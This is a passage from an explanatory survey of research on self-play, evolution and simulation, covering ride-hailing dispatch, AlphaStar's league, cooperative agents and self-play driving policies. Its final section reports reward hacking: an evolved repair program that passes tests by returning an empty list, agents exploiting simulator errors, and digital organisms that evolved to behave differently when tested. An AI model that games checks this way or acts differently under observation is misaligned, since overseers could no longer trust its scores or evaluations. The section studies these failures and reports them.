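Zhao and colleagues trained RideSkill on a week of Manhattan trip records and tested it on a separate day. They used the simulator described in *RideGym* (Zhao, Hu and Li, 2026), which has real roads but no congestion or accidents. Its default reward rises with trip length and the number of passengers, and falls with travel time and detours.

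The table gives averages over 12 hours of the test day, with 1,000 vehicles. MFRL is the best of the three reinforcement learning methods tested. In MFRL, each vehicle takes account of its neighbours' average behaviour.

| Method | Reward | Requests assigned | Requests delivered | Wait (minutes) | Detour (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest vehicle | 6,051 | 90% | 75% | 1.72 | 1.77 |
| Kuhn–Munkres | 5,765 | 88% | 74% | 1.59 | 1.90 |
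| MFRL | 6,850 | 93% | 81% | 1.51 | 1.13 |
| Earlier method evolved with a language model | 5,835 | 88% | 74% | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| One RideSkill skill, average | 4,876 | 72% | 61% | 2.35 | 1.12 |
| RideSkill without repositioning | 7,221 | 88% | 79% | 1.14 | 0.17 |
| RideSkill | 7,654 | 92% | 83% | 1.12 | 0.16 |

Kuhn–Munkres minimises the total pickup distance in each batch, and riders waited less than with the nearest-vehicle rule. But its reward was about 5% lower, because the reward depends on more than short pickups. The earlier evolved method also used Claude Opus 4.8, but it was at a disadvantage here because its designers had built it for unshared rides.

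RideSkill earned 12% more reward than MFRL. Part of this lead came from repositioning idle vehicles, which the version of MFRL in the test couldn't do. Without repositioning, the lead was 5%, and RideSkill left about 120 of every 1,000 requests unassigned, compared with 70 for MFRL.

RideSkill probably left behind many riders who wanted longer trips. Subtracting the detour from the average ride gives a direct journey of 4.9 minutes for RideSkill without repositioning and 5.4 minutes for MFRL. The difference was larger in tests with fleets of 200 to 1,500 vehicles, at 4.0 minutes for RideSkill and 5.3 for MFRL. One of the skills Zhao and colleagues print rejects a trip if the pickup and ride together would take too long. The average wait is a poor guide to how the riders left behind fare, because the wait of someone who gives up is counted only until they cancel.

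A change of objective can also have unwanted effects. When Zhao and colleagues told RideSkill in plain language to favour long trips, the average ride became 1.74 minutes longer, but 1.45 minutes of this was extra detour and only about 0.3 minutes came from longer direct journeys. The average wait doubled from 1.66 to 3.37 minutes, and the share of requests delivered fell from 82% to 72%.

Total reward also doesn't show how evenly the work is shared among drivers. In a separate set of tests, RideSkill without repositioning earned more reward than MFRL (9,328 compared with 7,365), but the distance travelled varied more between vehicles, with a standard deviation of 2,114 metres compared with 1,657. Adding repositioning to RideSkill reduced the standard deviation to 957 metres. These figures are only a rough guide to differences in income, which the published comparison doesn't include.

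RideSkill can also raise the matching scores of drivers who have earned less than average. Without repositioning, the strongest setting of this adjustment reduced the standard deviation in distance from 2,114 to 1,710 metres and left the reward almost unchanged. With repositioning, the same setting increased the standard deviation from 957 to 1,119 metres.

### How much selection contributed to RideSkill

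A skill goes through at most five generations of four children, so selection has only about twenty new programs to choose from. The language model must therefore supply most of the useful ideas. The combiner printed as an example comes from generation 0, before any selection. Zhao and colleagues don't compare RideSkill with a language model that writes the same number of programs independently, so their results don't show how much selection added.

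The results depended heavily on the choice of language model. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the process with GLM-5.1, the average reward over the 12 hours was 6,406, below MFRL's 6,850. GLM-5.1's version beat MFRL when the number or speed of the vehicles varied, but scored slightly lower, 5,648 to 5,714, when each vehicle had between one and four seats. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless say it beat every earlier method outside the training conditions.

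The published results for each language model come from one evolved system, so they don't show how much the outcome would vary if the search were repeated. *RideGym* also reports that the random exploration used in training can change the ranking of reinforcement learning methods, so MFRL might do better or worse with other settings. Company policy prevents the release of RideSkill's code, and nobody has reported a test with real passengers.

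### Judging whether two stimuli match

In delayed match-to-sample, a task researchers also use with animals, the agent sees one stimulus, waits, sees another and reports whether they are the same. It needs memory because the first stimulus is gone by the time it answers. It also has to combine the two stimuli nonlinearly.

Suppose each stimulus is 0 or 1. A linear rule multiplies the first stimulus by a weight w₁ and the second by w₂, adds a constant b, and answers "same" if the total is above zero. To get all four cases right, it would need:

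| First stimulus | Second stimulus | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Same | b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Same | w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Different | w₁ + b ≤ 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Different | w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two "same" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the two "different" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights works.

One extra neuron solves the problem. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two stimuli, each 0 or 1, and let the neuron's output h be 1 when both stimuli are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network gets all four cases right if it outputs "same" when 0.5 − x₁ − x₂ + 2h is above zero. It still has to store x₁ until x₂ arrives.

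### Evolving a network that can learn the task

Miconi (2023), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, evolved networks that could learn match-to-sample during their lives, even though none of their ancestors had encountered the task. This is harder than evolving a network to perform the task from birth.

Two binary stimuli form four possible pairs, and a task sets the correct answer, 0 or 1, for each pair, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tasks. Miconi withheld both match-to-sample and its mirror image, in which the answers are reversed, from evolution. If only match-to-sample had been withheld, a network could have evolved to do the mirror task and then learned only to swap its answers. These two are also the only tasks of the 16 that a linear rule can't do, so no task used in evolution required a nonlinear combination of the stimuli.

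Each network had about 70 neurons, all connected to one another. The strength of a connection was

w + π × p

where w is the starting weight, π is the connection's plasticity and p is what it has learned. Each individual had its own w and π, which stayed fixed for life. Its p started at zero and changed with experience. A connection with a π of zero could never learn.

To learn, the network relied on small random nudges to its neurons. Each connection kept a fading record of these nudges, multiplied by the signal it was carrying at the time. After every answer, the network updated p:

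new p = p + 0.03 × R × record

R is the reward, the negative of the error's size. The update pushes the neurons strongly against the recent nudges after a large error but changes little after a small one. Over many trials, the network therefore reverses harmful nudges more than helpful ones, and its errors should fall.

Each individual lived for 400 trials of one randomly chosen task. Its score for selection was its average error over the last 100 trials, so it had time to learn first. In each generation, an evolution strategy tested 500 altered copies of w and π. Inheritance was Darwinian, so the learned values p were not passed on.

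Miconi ran this for 1,000 generations, or 200 million trials, and repeated it six times. He chose evolution for the outer loop because he thought each life, at 20,000 time steps, was too long to calculate gradients through.

At generation 0, the networks learned little during their lifetimes. After 1,000 generations, they could learn the match-to-sample task from the stimuli and the error signal. Miconi plots their accuracy as a curve but doesn't state a final percentage.

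He also changed or removed parts of the system. For the tests without any plasticity, he withheld an easier task, in which the answer is 1 unless both stimuli are 1.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No plasticity | Failed on the training tasks and the easier withheld task |
| No plasticity, twice as many neurons | Also failed |
| Plasticity only among ten neurons | Learned match-to-sample, but less efficiently |
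| Plasticity only between the two output neurons | No better than chance on the withheld task |
| No evolution, one life with 1,000 successive tasks | No better than chance on match-to-sample |

These results suggest that the networks needed both evolution and learning during life. The evidence that they needed evolution is weaker than it looks, because the network with one long life had 400,000 trials to learn from, while a full run of evolution had 500 times as many. A longer life might have produced better results.

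Miconi then tried to tell from the neurons' activity whether the stimuli matched. At generation 0, he couldn't do so reliably. After evolution he could, and learning made the signal more stable around the time of the answer. Evolution may therefore have built most of the comparison into the network, which then had to learn how to use it.

The experiment doesn't show that the networks acquired a general idea of sameness, because they practised on all four possible pairs of stimuli. An experimenter can test an animal for generalisation by training it on one set of pictures and then showing it new ones, but Miconi accepts that the stimuli here were too simple for such a test. Each individual also learned only one task, so the experiment can't show whether learning one task would help or interfere with another.

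### Similar accuracy from different strategies

*Computational evolution of decision-making strategies* (Kvam, Cesario and colleagues, 2015) describes agents that evolved to make a different two-way choice. Each agent watched a stream of unreliable clues and decided which of two sources was producing them. The agents were small circuits of logic gates and didn't learn during their lives, so selection alone shaped their behaviour.

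In the easiest condition, 81% of the clues eventually pointed to the correct source, 1% pointed to the wrong one and the rest were neutral. In the hardest, 36% pointed to the correct source and 16% to the wrong one. An agent could see up to 100 clues but had to wait for 10 to 50 of them, depending on the condition, before answering.

Each population had 100 agents, and each agent made 100 decisions. An agent's chance of having offspring was proportional to its number of correct decisions, so an agent with 80 correct left twice as many offspring on average as one with 40. Kvam and colleagues ran 100 populations for 10,000 generations in each of 63 conditions.

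Most populations reached nearly perfect accuracy. The main exceptions were populations that faced difficult clues and a short compulsory wait, and in one of these conditions accuracy reached only 82%. Kvam and colleagues suggest that a longer wait made complex strategies easier to evolve by giving agents more information before they answered.

In easy conditions, the successful agents relied mainly on the last few clues and ended with about 15 to 20 connections, fewer than they had started with. In difficult conditions, they used a longer history of clues and had up to about 35 connections. The score didn't penalise large circuits, but small ones may have survived better because mutations had fewer parts to damage.

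A calculation shows why the easy conditions allowed a simpler strategy. Once the clues have reached full strength, an agent that follows the first one that isn't neutral will be right 81/82, or 99%, of the time in the easiest condition. In the hardest, it will be right only 36/52, or 69%, of the time. If the agent instead waits until one source is four clues ahead, its accuracy in the hardest condition rises to

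1 / (1 + (16/36)⁴) = 96%

Two agents could therefore both score above 95% in the conditions they evolved in, even though one counts the clues and the other follows the first clue it gets. Testing both in the hardest condition would reveal the difference.

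## Agents that adapt only to one another

The other agents in a simulated world are part of the conditions an agent learns in, just as the clues or the roads are. An agent that always trains with the same opponents, partners or fellow drivers can come to depend on their habits. Its training scores won't show this, because it earned them with those same agents.

### One opponent: the air hockey test

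The effect can be large, as in a competition for robot arms that play air hockey. The organisers supplied a ready-made player to practise against in simulation. Orsula (2024), in *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent against that player alone and another, otherwise in the same way, by self-play against a pool of up to 25 opponents. Every 1,000 episodes, a frozen copy of the learner joined the pool, replacing a random member once the pool was full.

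| Match | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained on one opponent v. the organisers' player | 14.5 to 0.1 |
| Trained by self-play v. the organisers' player | 6.1 to 0.2 |
| Trained on one opponent v. trained by self-play | 0.7 to 14.3 |

The specialist scored more than twice as many goals against the organisers' player as the self-play agent did. A designer who selected on that score would have kept the specialist, but it lost to the self-play agent by more than 13 goals a match. Neither had practised against the other.

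Orsula hoped that his learning method would make varied opponents unnecessary. His agents build a model of the game and practise in sequences it generates, and he thought the randomness in those sequences might prepare them for unfamiliar opponents. The result contradicted this, although he calls his experiments preliminary and compared one agent of each kind.

Self-play also makes progress harder to see. The self-play agent's reward stayed level for most of its training even though its play kept improving, largely because its opponents were improving too.

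### Why beating the latest opponent can lead in circles

Orsula's pool contained old copies as well as recent ones. The old copies matter because an agent that trains only against its latest version can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the latest version always plays rock, the next one learns to play paper, the one after that learns scissors, and the one after that goes back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, so a chart of wins against the latest opponent would show constant success even though the agent was no better overall.

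*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) traces the problem to the type of game. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C, so every win against the latest version of an agent is real progress. Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive, so a new version can beat the last one but lose to an older one.

Fictitious self-play avoids the circle by drawing opponents at random from all past versions. If the first version plays rock, the best reply is paper, so the second version plays paper. Paper is still the best reply to this history of half rock and half paper, because it wins half its games and draws the rest, while scissors wins half and loses half. Scissors does as well as paper only after another version has played paper. The agent switches to a new move only when that move does better against the whole history, so the switches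 come further apart as the history grows, and the history drifts towards a third of each move. No opponent can beat that mixture on average. The latest version still plays a single move, so the safe strategy is to play as a version picked at random from the history.

Other methods calculate which mixture of the strategies found so far is hardest to beat, then train a new strategy against it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, such a method starts with rock, adds paper, then scissors, and quickly arrives at an equal mixture of the three. However, the calculation requires results for every strategy against every other, which take a great deal of computing to obtain in a longer game.

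### AlphaStar's league

The strategy game StarCraft II has the same circular structure on a much larger scale. Players build armies from many types of unit, and a type that beats one may lose to another. In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the top league of human players. According to *AlphaStar* (2019), even fictitious self-play had failed to produce strong agents, so DeepMind's engineers added agents trained to expose other agents' weaknesses.

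Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league with twelve agents in training:

| Agents | Number | Opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | Main agents and past players, the difficult ones more often | To beat everyone |
| Main exploiters | 3 | Current main agents only | To find faults in the main agents |
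| League exploiters | 6 | Past players, the difficult ones more often | To find faults that the whole league shares |

The league selected difficult opponents by choosing each past player in proportion to how often that player beat the learner. Suppose the learner beats X in 90% of games, Y in 50% and Z in 20%. X, Y and Z then beat the learner in 10%, 50% and 80% of games, so the learner plays 7% of its games against difficult opponents with X, 36% with Y and 57% with Z. Most of these games are against Z, the opponent it handles worst, but it still plays X often enough for its results to show if it forgets how to beat X.

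The agents regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league, which grew to almost 900 players in 44 days. DeepMind reset the exploiters from time to time so they would look for new weaknesses. Each agent learned by gradient updates, and strong agents did not replace weak ones. An exploiter with one good trick could therefore stay in the league even if most other players could beat it, whereas population-based training would probably have removed it.

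Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in a simpler setting with one map and one type of army. The last column gives the agent's win rate against whichever past version of itself it did worst against, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo rating | Win rate against worst past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | About 70% |
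| Past versions, difficult ones more often | 1,273 | About 70% |
| Half latest version, half difficult past versions | 1,540 | About 70% |

Training only against the latest version produced a strong agent that had forgotten how to beat at least one of its predecessors. Training only against past versions prevented this but slowed learning. Splitting training evenly between the two avoided both problems. Adding main exploiters raised the Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. By the Elo formula, an agent rated 1,824 should win about 84% of its games against one rated 1,540.

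The league also depended on human games. Its agents started by imitating recorded players, and during reinforcement learning they lost reward when their choices differed from what they had learned by imitation. In the simpler setting, agents trained without human data reached a rating of only 149.

The finished AlphaStar agents ranked above 99.8% of players on the official server. They played anonymously, so opponents couldn't study them. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings don't measure how AlphaStar would fare against someone who played it repeatedly. Two professional testers had beaten the Capture the Flag agents that way.

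### When two solutions are equally good

Cooperation creates a different problem. When two cars meet on a narrow road, they can pass if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, but they block each other if one keeps right and the other keeps left. The choice of side is a convention, because either side works equally well as long as everyone chooses the same one.

Under self-play, both cars run the same policy. If it moves right with probability p, the cars pass with probability

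p² + (1 − p)²

If each car independently chooses a given side with probability p, two cars choose the same side with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.5 when p is 0.5, 0.52 when p is 0.6, and 1 when p is either 0 or 1. The slope is 4p − 2, which is positive above 0.5 and negative below it. Training therefore strengthens whichever slight preference the network started with, until every car keeps to the same side.

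Selection spreads the majority's habit. If 70% of a population of cars keeps right, a car that keeps right gets past about 70% of the cars it meets, and one that keeps left gets past about 30%. Copying the successful cars therefore makes keeping right more common.

Suppose two teams train separate populations. Both reach a perfect score, but there is an even chance that they have settled on different sides. If so, a car from one population will block every car it meets from the other. More training can't fix this, because the cars already make no mistakes within their own population.

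In rock-paper-scissors, an agent can protect itself against every opponent by playing each move a third of the time. The passing game has no equivalent, because a car that chooses its side at random gets past only half of the others, whatever they do. To do better, it has to know the local rule or watch which way the other car is moving.

### Cooking with strangers

Carroll, Shah and colleagues studied the problem with human participants in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Both get the same reward for each delivery, so neither gains by getting in the other's way.

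The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others by population-based training (PBT), in a population whose members cooked with one another. They trained another agent with a partner that imitated recorded human players. The self-play and PBT agents worked very well with partners of their own kind but much worse with people. The agent trained with the imitation partner generally did better with people than the self-play and PBT agents did.

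PBT compared these agents by how well they cooked with other members of the population, so it favoured those that fitted in. A population can therefore offer less variety of partners than one might expect. Suppose the kitchen is a ring around a central counter. Two cooks who both walk clockwise never meet, so a population can settle on clockwise, though anticlockwise would work equally well. A person who walks anticlockwise then runs into the agent on every lap.

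Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), deliberately creates a varied set of partners. It trains many self-play agents from different random starts, so that they can settle on different conventions. It saves each agent at several stages of training, from a beginner that achieves almost nothing to the fully trained agent. A new agent then trains with the whole collection while the partners stay fixed.

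No single convention always works with such partners, so the new agent has to respond to what each one does. Training with the beginners teaches it to cope with slow or clumsy partners. In Overcooked tests, it worked better with people than ordinary self-play agents did, and people preferred it as a partner. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to work with people without human data. But the kitchens were small, and the method can only prepare an agent for habits that appear among its training partners.

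### Self-play drivers in unfamiliar traffic

Driving combines both problems, since each driver wants to make progress but must coordinate with the others. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested whether drivers trained by self-play can cope with other kinds of traffic. They argue that nuPlan's Val14 test is too easy to show this. PDM, a rule-based planner that follows its lane and checks 15 possible speeds for collisions, scores 92.1 on it.

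The BehaviorBench benchmark uses scenes from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. It has one set of 1,000 scenes chosen for features such as crossing paths and near misses, and another of 1,000 random scenes. The tested driver meets eight kinds of traffic in turn, including rule-based IDM cars, cars trained by self-play, and cars that repeat their recorded movements. The driver scores zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise its score depends on comfort, alignment with the lane and position within it.

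The table gives some of the scores on the difficult scenes, out of 100. SMART is a network trained to imitate human driving.

| Driver | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | Cautious traffic | Recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (PPO) | 59.5 | 46.7 | 44.3 | 38.8 |
| PDM | 29.1 | 24.0 | 16.5 | 20.6 |
| SMART | 33.3 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 |
| PDM combined with PPO | 59.4 | 48.5 | 47.6 | 41.7 |

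The self-play driver scored best among cars like itself, but it lost a third of its score among recorded cars. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to the agents it trained with. The scores alone don't prove this, because PDM, which never trained with other agents, also lost 29% when the traffic was changed in the same way. Recorded cars are harder to drive among because they don't react to the tested driver.

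SMART provides better evidence because it was the only driver in the table that did better among recorded cars than among self-play cars, as one would expect if it had learned some of the habits of the people in the recordings. Its score among recorded cars was still slightly below that of the self-play driver, which is much better at reaching its goal in heavy traffic.

Collision rates support the same conclusion. During 100 billion steps of training, the self-play driver caused almost no collisions among other self-play cars. Among IDM cars it caused at least ten times as many, and the rate did not steadily improve. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane position, widened the gap. The gap probably exists because two self-play cars both act to avoid a collision, as the Tartu cars did when they met at junctions without knowing who had priority, while an IDM car won't steer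 out of the way.

These results don't show that all self-play has the same weakness. The driver in this test scored 67.2 on Val14, against Gigaflow's 93.8, and trained for a tenth as many steps. It also had a fixed reward, so it met only one style of driving. Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's random reward weights with narrowing the gap but did not test Gigaflow itself.

Their remedy was to let PDM drive and switch to the self-play network only when every option PDM evaluated would fail. This combination had the highest score in 15 of 16 comparisons across both sets of scenes. It relies less on other drivers' habits because it uses the self-play network less often.

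### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Other researchers give the network a reason to share people's habits. They first train a reference policy to imitate recorded drivers. Then they train a new policy by self-play, with a penalty for choosing actions with different probabilities from the reference. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(reference ‖ policy) = sum over actions of reference(a) × ln[reference(a) / policy(a)]

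Suppose recorded drivers wait at a junction 90% of the time and go the other 10%. A policy that does the same has a penalty of zero. One that waits 10% of the time and goes 90% has a penalty of 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or 1.76. A weight λ sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify such a difference.

In the passing game, even a small λ can determine which side the cars choose. The reward has no slope when p is 0.5, so a reference that usually keeps right will push p above 0.5, and the reward will then push it further toward 1. Human data can therefore break a tie between good solutions without teaching the car how to drive.

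Human-regularised PPO, which Cornelisse and Vinitsky proposed in 2024, adds this kind of penalty to ordinary PPO. Their simulator ran at only 2,000 steps a second, so training took five days for 140 million steps. SPACeR, from Applied Intuition, replaced the simple reference with a large pretrained model of traffic. As Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) explain in *SPACER*, the reference sees the whole scene, while the policy it guides sees only what is near its own car. SPACeR changes the training in two ways:

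reward = task reward + α × ln reference(action)

objective = PPO objective − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The KL term here reverses the order of the policy and the reference, which matters when people behave in more than one way. If half of drivers wait and half go, a policy that waits 99% of the time has a penalty of 1.61 with the reference first and 0.64 with the policy first. Putting the reference first therefore penalises a policy more for rarely doing something people often do.

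Chang and colleagues measured realism with Waymo's Sim Agents Challenge, which compares simulated cars' speeds, distances and road positions with those in recordings. CAT-K is an imitation model like SMART, but trained further in simulation.

| Method | Realism | Average position error of best attempt (metres) | Scenes simulated per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO self-play | 0.710 | 12.7 | 212 |
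| Human-regularised PPO | 0.716 | 12.3 | 212 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 | 212 |
| CAT-K | 0.766 | 1.5 | 22.5 |

The simpler anchor hardly changed the realism score. SPACeR closed a little over half the gap between self-play and CAT-K, with a network about a fiftieth of CAT-K's size. Nearly all the gain came from the KL term. Rewarding likely actions without the KL term lowered realism slightly, perhaps because this pushes the policy towards the most common action, even though people's actions vary.

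The quality of the reference mattered less than one might expect. Training with a small reference that scored only 0.636 still produced a policy that scored 0.732, so the policy evidently learned from the reference without copying its mistakes.

A realism score can also penalise good driving. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a car park while SPACeR's car continued along the road. SPACeR's car had done nothing wrong, but it got a lower realism score because it didn't make the same choice.

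### How far 30 minutes of driving goes

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, asked how much human data the anchor needs. They trained reference policies on 10 minutes to 30 hours of data, then added λ × KL(reference ‖ policy) to the loss that PPO minimises. They deliberately kept the reward simple, giving 1 point for reaching the goal, minus 1 for a collision or leaving the road, and nothing else. Each policy trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

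The policies were tested on 10,000 new scenes in which every other road user repeated its recorded movements. A recorded car can run into the tested car from behind, so collisions caused by the tested car were counted separately.

| Training | Human driving data | All collisions | Collisions it caused | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
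| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| SMART with further training | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

With thirty minutes of data, the car caused two-thirds fewer collisions, and more data made little difference. The remaining collisions were also less severe. Without an anchor, 23% of collisions (about 50) changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 2% (one collision) for the anchored policy. Realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725, compared with 0.755 for SMART.

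Anchored cars left the road about twice as often as unanchored ones, and took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene instead of 3.8. Cornelisse and colleagues consider the slower driving an improvement, because the reward loses value with time, which leads an unanchored car to rush. But a slower car has more time to stop and hits things less hard, so some of the gain in safety may come from lower speed and not from sharing people's conventions. A self-play driver with an ordinary speed limit would have been a useful comparison.

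Recorded cars are also an imperfect substitute for people. Cornelisse and colleagues trained another group of drivers directly among recordings, which caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of the recorded scenes, fewer than any anchored policy. When these drivers drove among copies of themselves, their collision rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2%. They had specialised in traffic that never reacts, much as Orsula's first agent had in one opponent. A low collision rate among recordings may therefore partly measure how well a car can avoid traffic that doesn't react to it.

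On the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored policies caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases, though they still did better than the others. Nobody has reported a test of these policies with human drivers who can respond.

### The case for training without human data

According to Cornelisse and colleagues, modern simulation software can generate between 300,000 and 20 million steps a second on one consumer graphics card, whereas an hour of human driving takes an hour to record. Recordings also contain few of the situations that follow a serious mistake, so an agent trained to imitate them has little guidance once it has made one. Agents trained by self-play start by driving randomly, so they get plenty of practice at recovering. Gigaflow did well on three benchmarks without any recordings of people, although Cornelisse and colleagues point out that it needed nine individually tuned reward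 terms.

Some failures in unfamiliar traffic may have little to do with conventions. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *CounterPlay* that a well-trained self-play driver fails mostly by running out of time, because it keeps giving way or waits in a deadlock. Their method reruns the same network from a moment before such a failure, with different reward weights ranging from cautious to aggressive. It keeps an attempt only if the car reaches its goal and no other vehicle has a collision it would otherwise have avoided. The attempt must then succeed again with fresh random choices before the network learns from it.

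This took one billion further steps, 1% of the original training, and used no human driving to guide the policy. Wei and colleagues report the best scores so far on BehaviorBench in all eight kinds of traffic. The network practised only among its own copies, so the improvement evidently carries over to other kinds of agents. However, the driving styles it tried included the benchmark's own cautious, normal and aggressive settings, so the method was partly fitted to the test.

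Another objection to human data is that it reflects the habits of the place where it was collected. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) took a policy trained to imitate drivers in Boston, where people drive on the right, and tested it in Singapore, where they drive on the left. It reached its goal in only 42% of the Singapore scenes. They then trained it by self-play on Singapore's map, with a KL penalty for departing from the Boston policy. Its success rate rose to over 90%, and its realism, measured against Singapore drivers, rose from 0.679 to about 0.765.

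The map gives the direction of every lane, so the cars could tell which side of the road to use in Singapore without examples from drivers there. It doesn't show other habits, such as how small a gap drivers will accept when they merge. The adapted policy would have to carry those over from Boston or develop them by driving among copies of itself.

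## Gaming the score and exploiting the simulator

A driver that copes only with copies of itself has fitted its training partners too closely. A population can also fit a faulty score or simulator too closely. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the specified measure in a way its designers did not intend. It can happen because the measure does not match the goal, the simulator does not match the world, or members of the population can recognise a test.

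Selection finds such loopholes readily because it tries many variants and copies those that score highest, whether or not they do the task. Suppose one altered network in 10,000 earns a very high score without doing the task. A genetic algorithm with 100 cars tests 20,000 networks in 200 generations, so the chance that at least one of them cheats this way is about 86%. If the ten best cars become parents with ten offspring each, the cheating network has ten offspring in the next generation. Unless mutation breaks the trick, the offspring of those ten can fill the whole population one generation later.

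### A measure that misstates the goal

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. One researcher, Peter Krcah, wanted creatures built from connected blocks to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally also a tall tower that scored well by standing still.

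Krcah then measured how far off the ground a creature raised the block that had started lowest, so a motionless tower now scored nothing. Some of the new creatures improved on the earlier jumps nearly tenfold, and they were extremely tall. Krcah watched them and saw a long thin pole with a few large blocks at the top. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

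Evolution could change the jumpers' bodies, and it produced shapes for which height was a poor indicator of how well they jumped. Either measure would have ranked the jumpers fairly if they had all had the same small body.

Evolved software has the same weakness. GenProg, a program that evolves repairs to faulty code, scores each version by the number of tests it passes. For one faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. The testers hadn't checked that the output contained all the input numbers, because no human programmer would have discarded them.

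### A simulator that misstates the world

Even a good measure fails if the simulated physics allows something impossible. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim. His simulator advanced time in small steps using Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. The textbook example of its error is a weight swinging back and forth on a spring. Each step multiplies the weight's energy by

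1 + (ω × Δt)²

where ω is how fast it swings, in radians per second, and Δt is the length of the step in seconds. A real spring never gains energy from nothing. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the simulated one gains 1% per step if ω is 1, and 25% per step if ω is 5.

Sims's simulator worked well for ordinary movement, but errors built up when parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the energy they gained from these errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

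Nick Cheney and colleagues had a related problem with soft-bodied robots. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, and the robots evolved to have only a few. Longer steps let cells sink further into the ground before the simulator pushed them back up. A cell moving down at 1 metre per second sinks 1 mm in a 1-millisecond step, but 1 cm in a 10-millisecond step. The push took no effort from the robots, which used it to vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping at the ground and changed the rule for choosing the time step.

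A simulator can also be a neural network that has learned to imitate a game. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent for the shooting game in *World Models* evolved entirely inside such a network. Its task was to avoid monsters' fireballs, and it found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the monsters from firing at all. If a fireball began to form, the agent could put it out by moving in a certain way, which is impossible in the real game.

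Learned simulators are easy to exploit because they are reliable only in situations like those in their training data, and an agent can earn a high score by leaving those situations. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller also received the simulator's internal state as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of their work, describes agents that usually got the perfect score of 2,100 in the learned game but did worse than random play in the real one.

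More training data would not necessarily solve the problem, since a simulator can be accurate on average and still lead selection to the wrong policy. Suppose it scores 99 of 100 policies correctly, all below 100 points, but gives 200 points to one whose true score is 10. Its average error is 1.9 points, yet selection picks the policy whose score is wrong by 190. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) calls this simulator exploitation, or the reality gap, and starts from the premise that no simulator copies reality perfectly.

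### A test that members can recognise

Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster, and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to know how organisms adapt to a high mutation rate, so he tried to stop them from getting faster. After each mutation, his system paused, moved the mutant to a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

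The copying rate stayed level at first and then began to rise, which should have been impossible. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. The survivors had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, but copied quickly everywhere else.

Ofria's system deleted mutants that were faster everywhere, but mutants that were faster only on inputs the test didn't use survived. The test therefore selected for organisms that behaved differently under test, and the organisms didn't have to understand that they were being tested.

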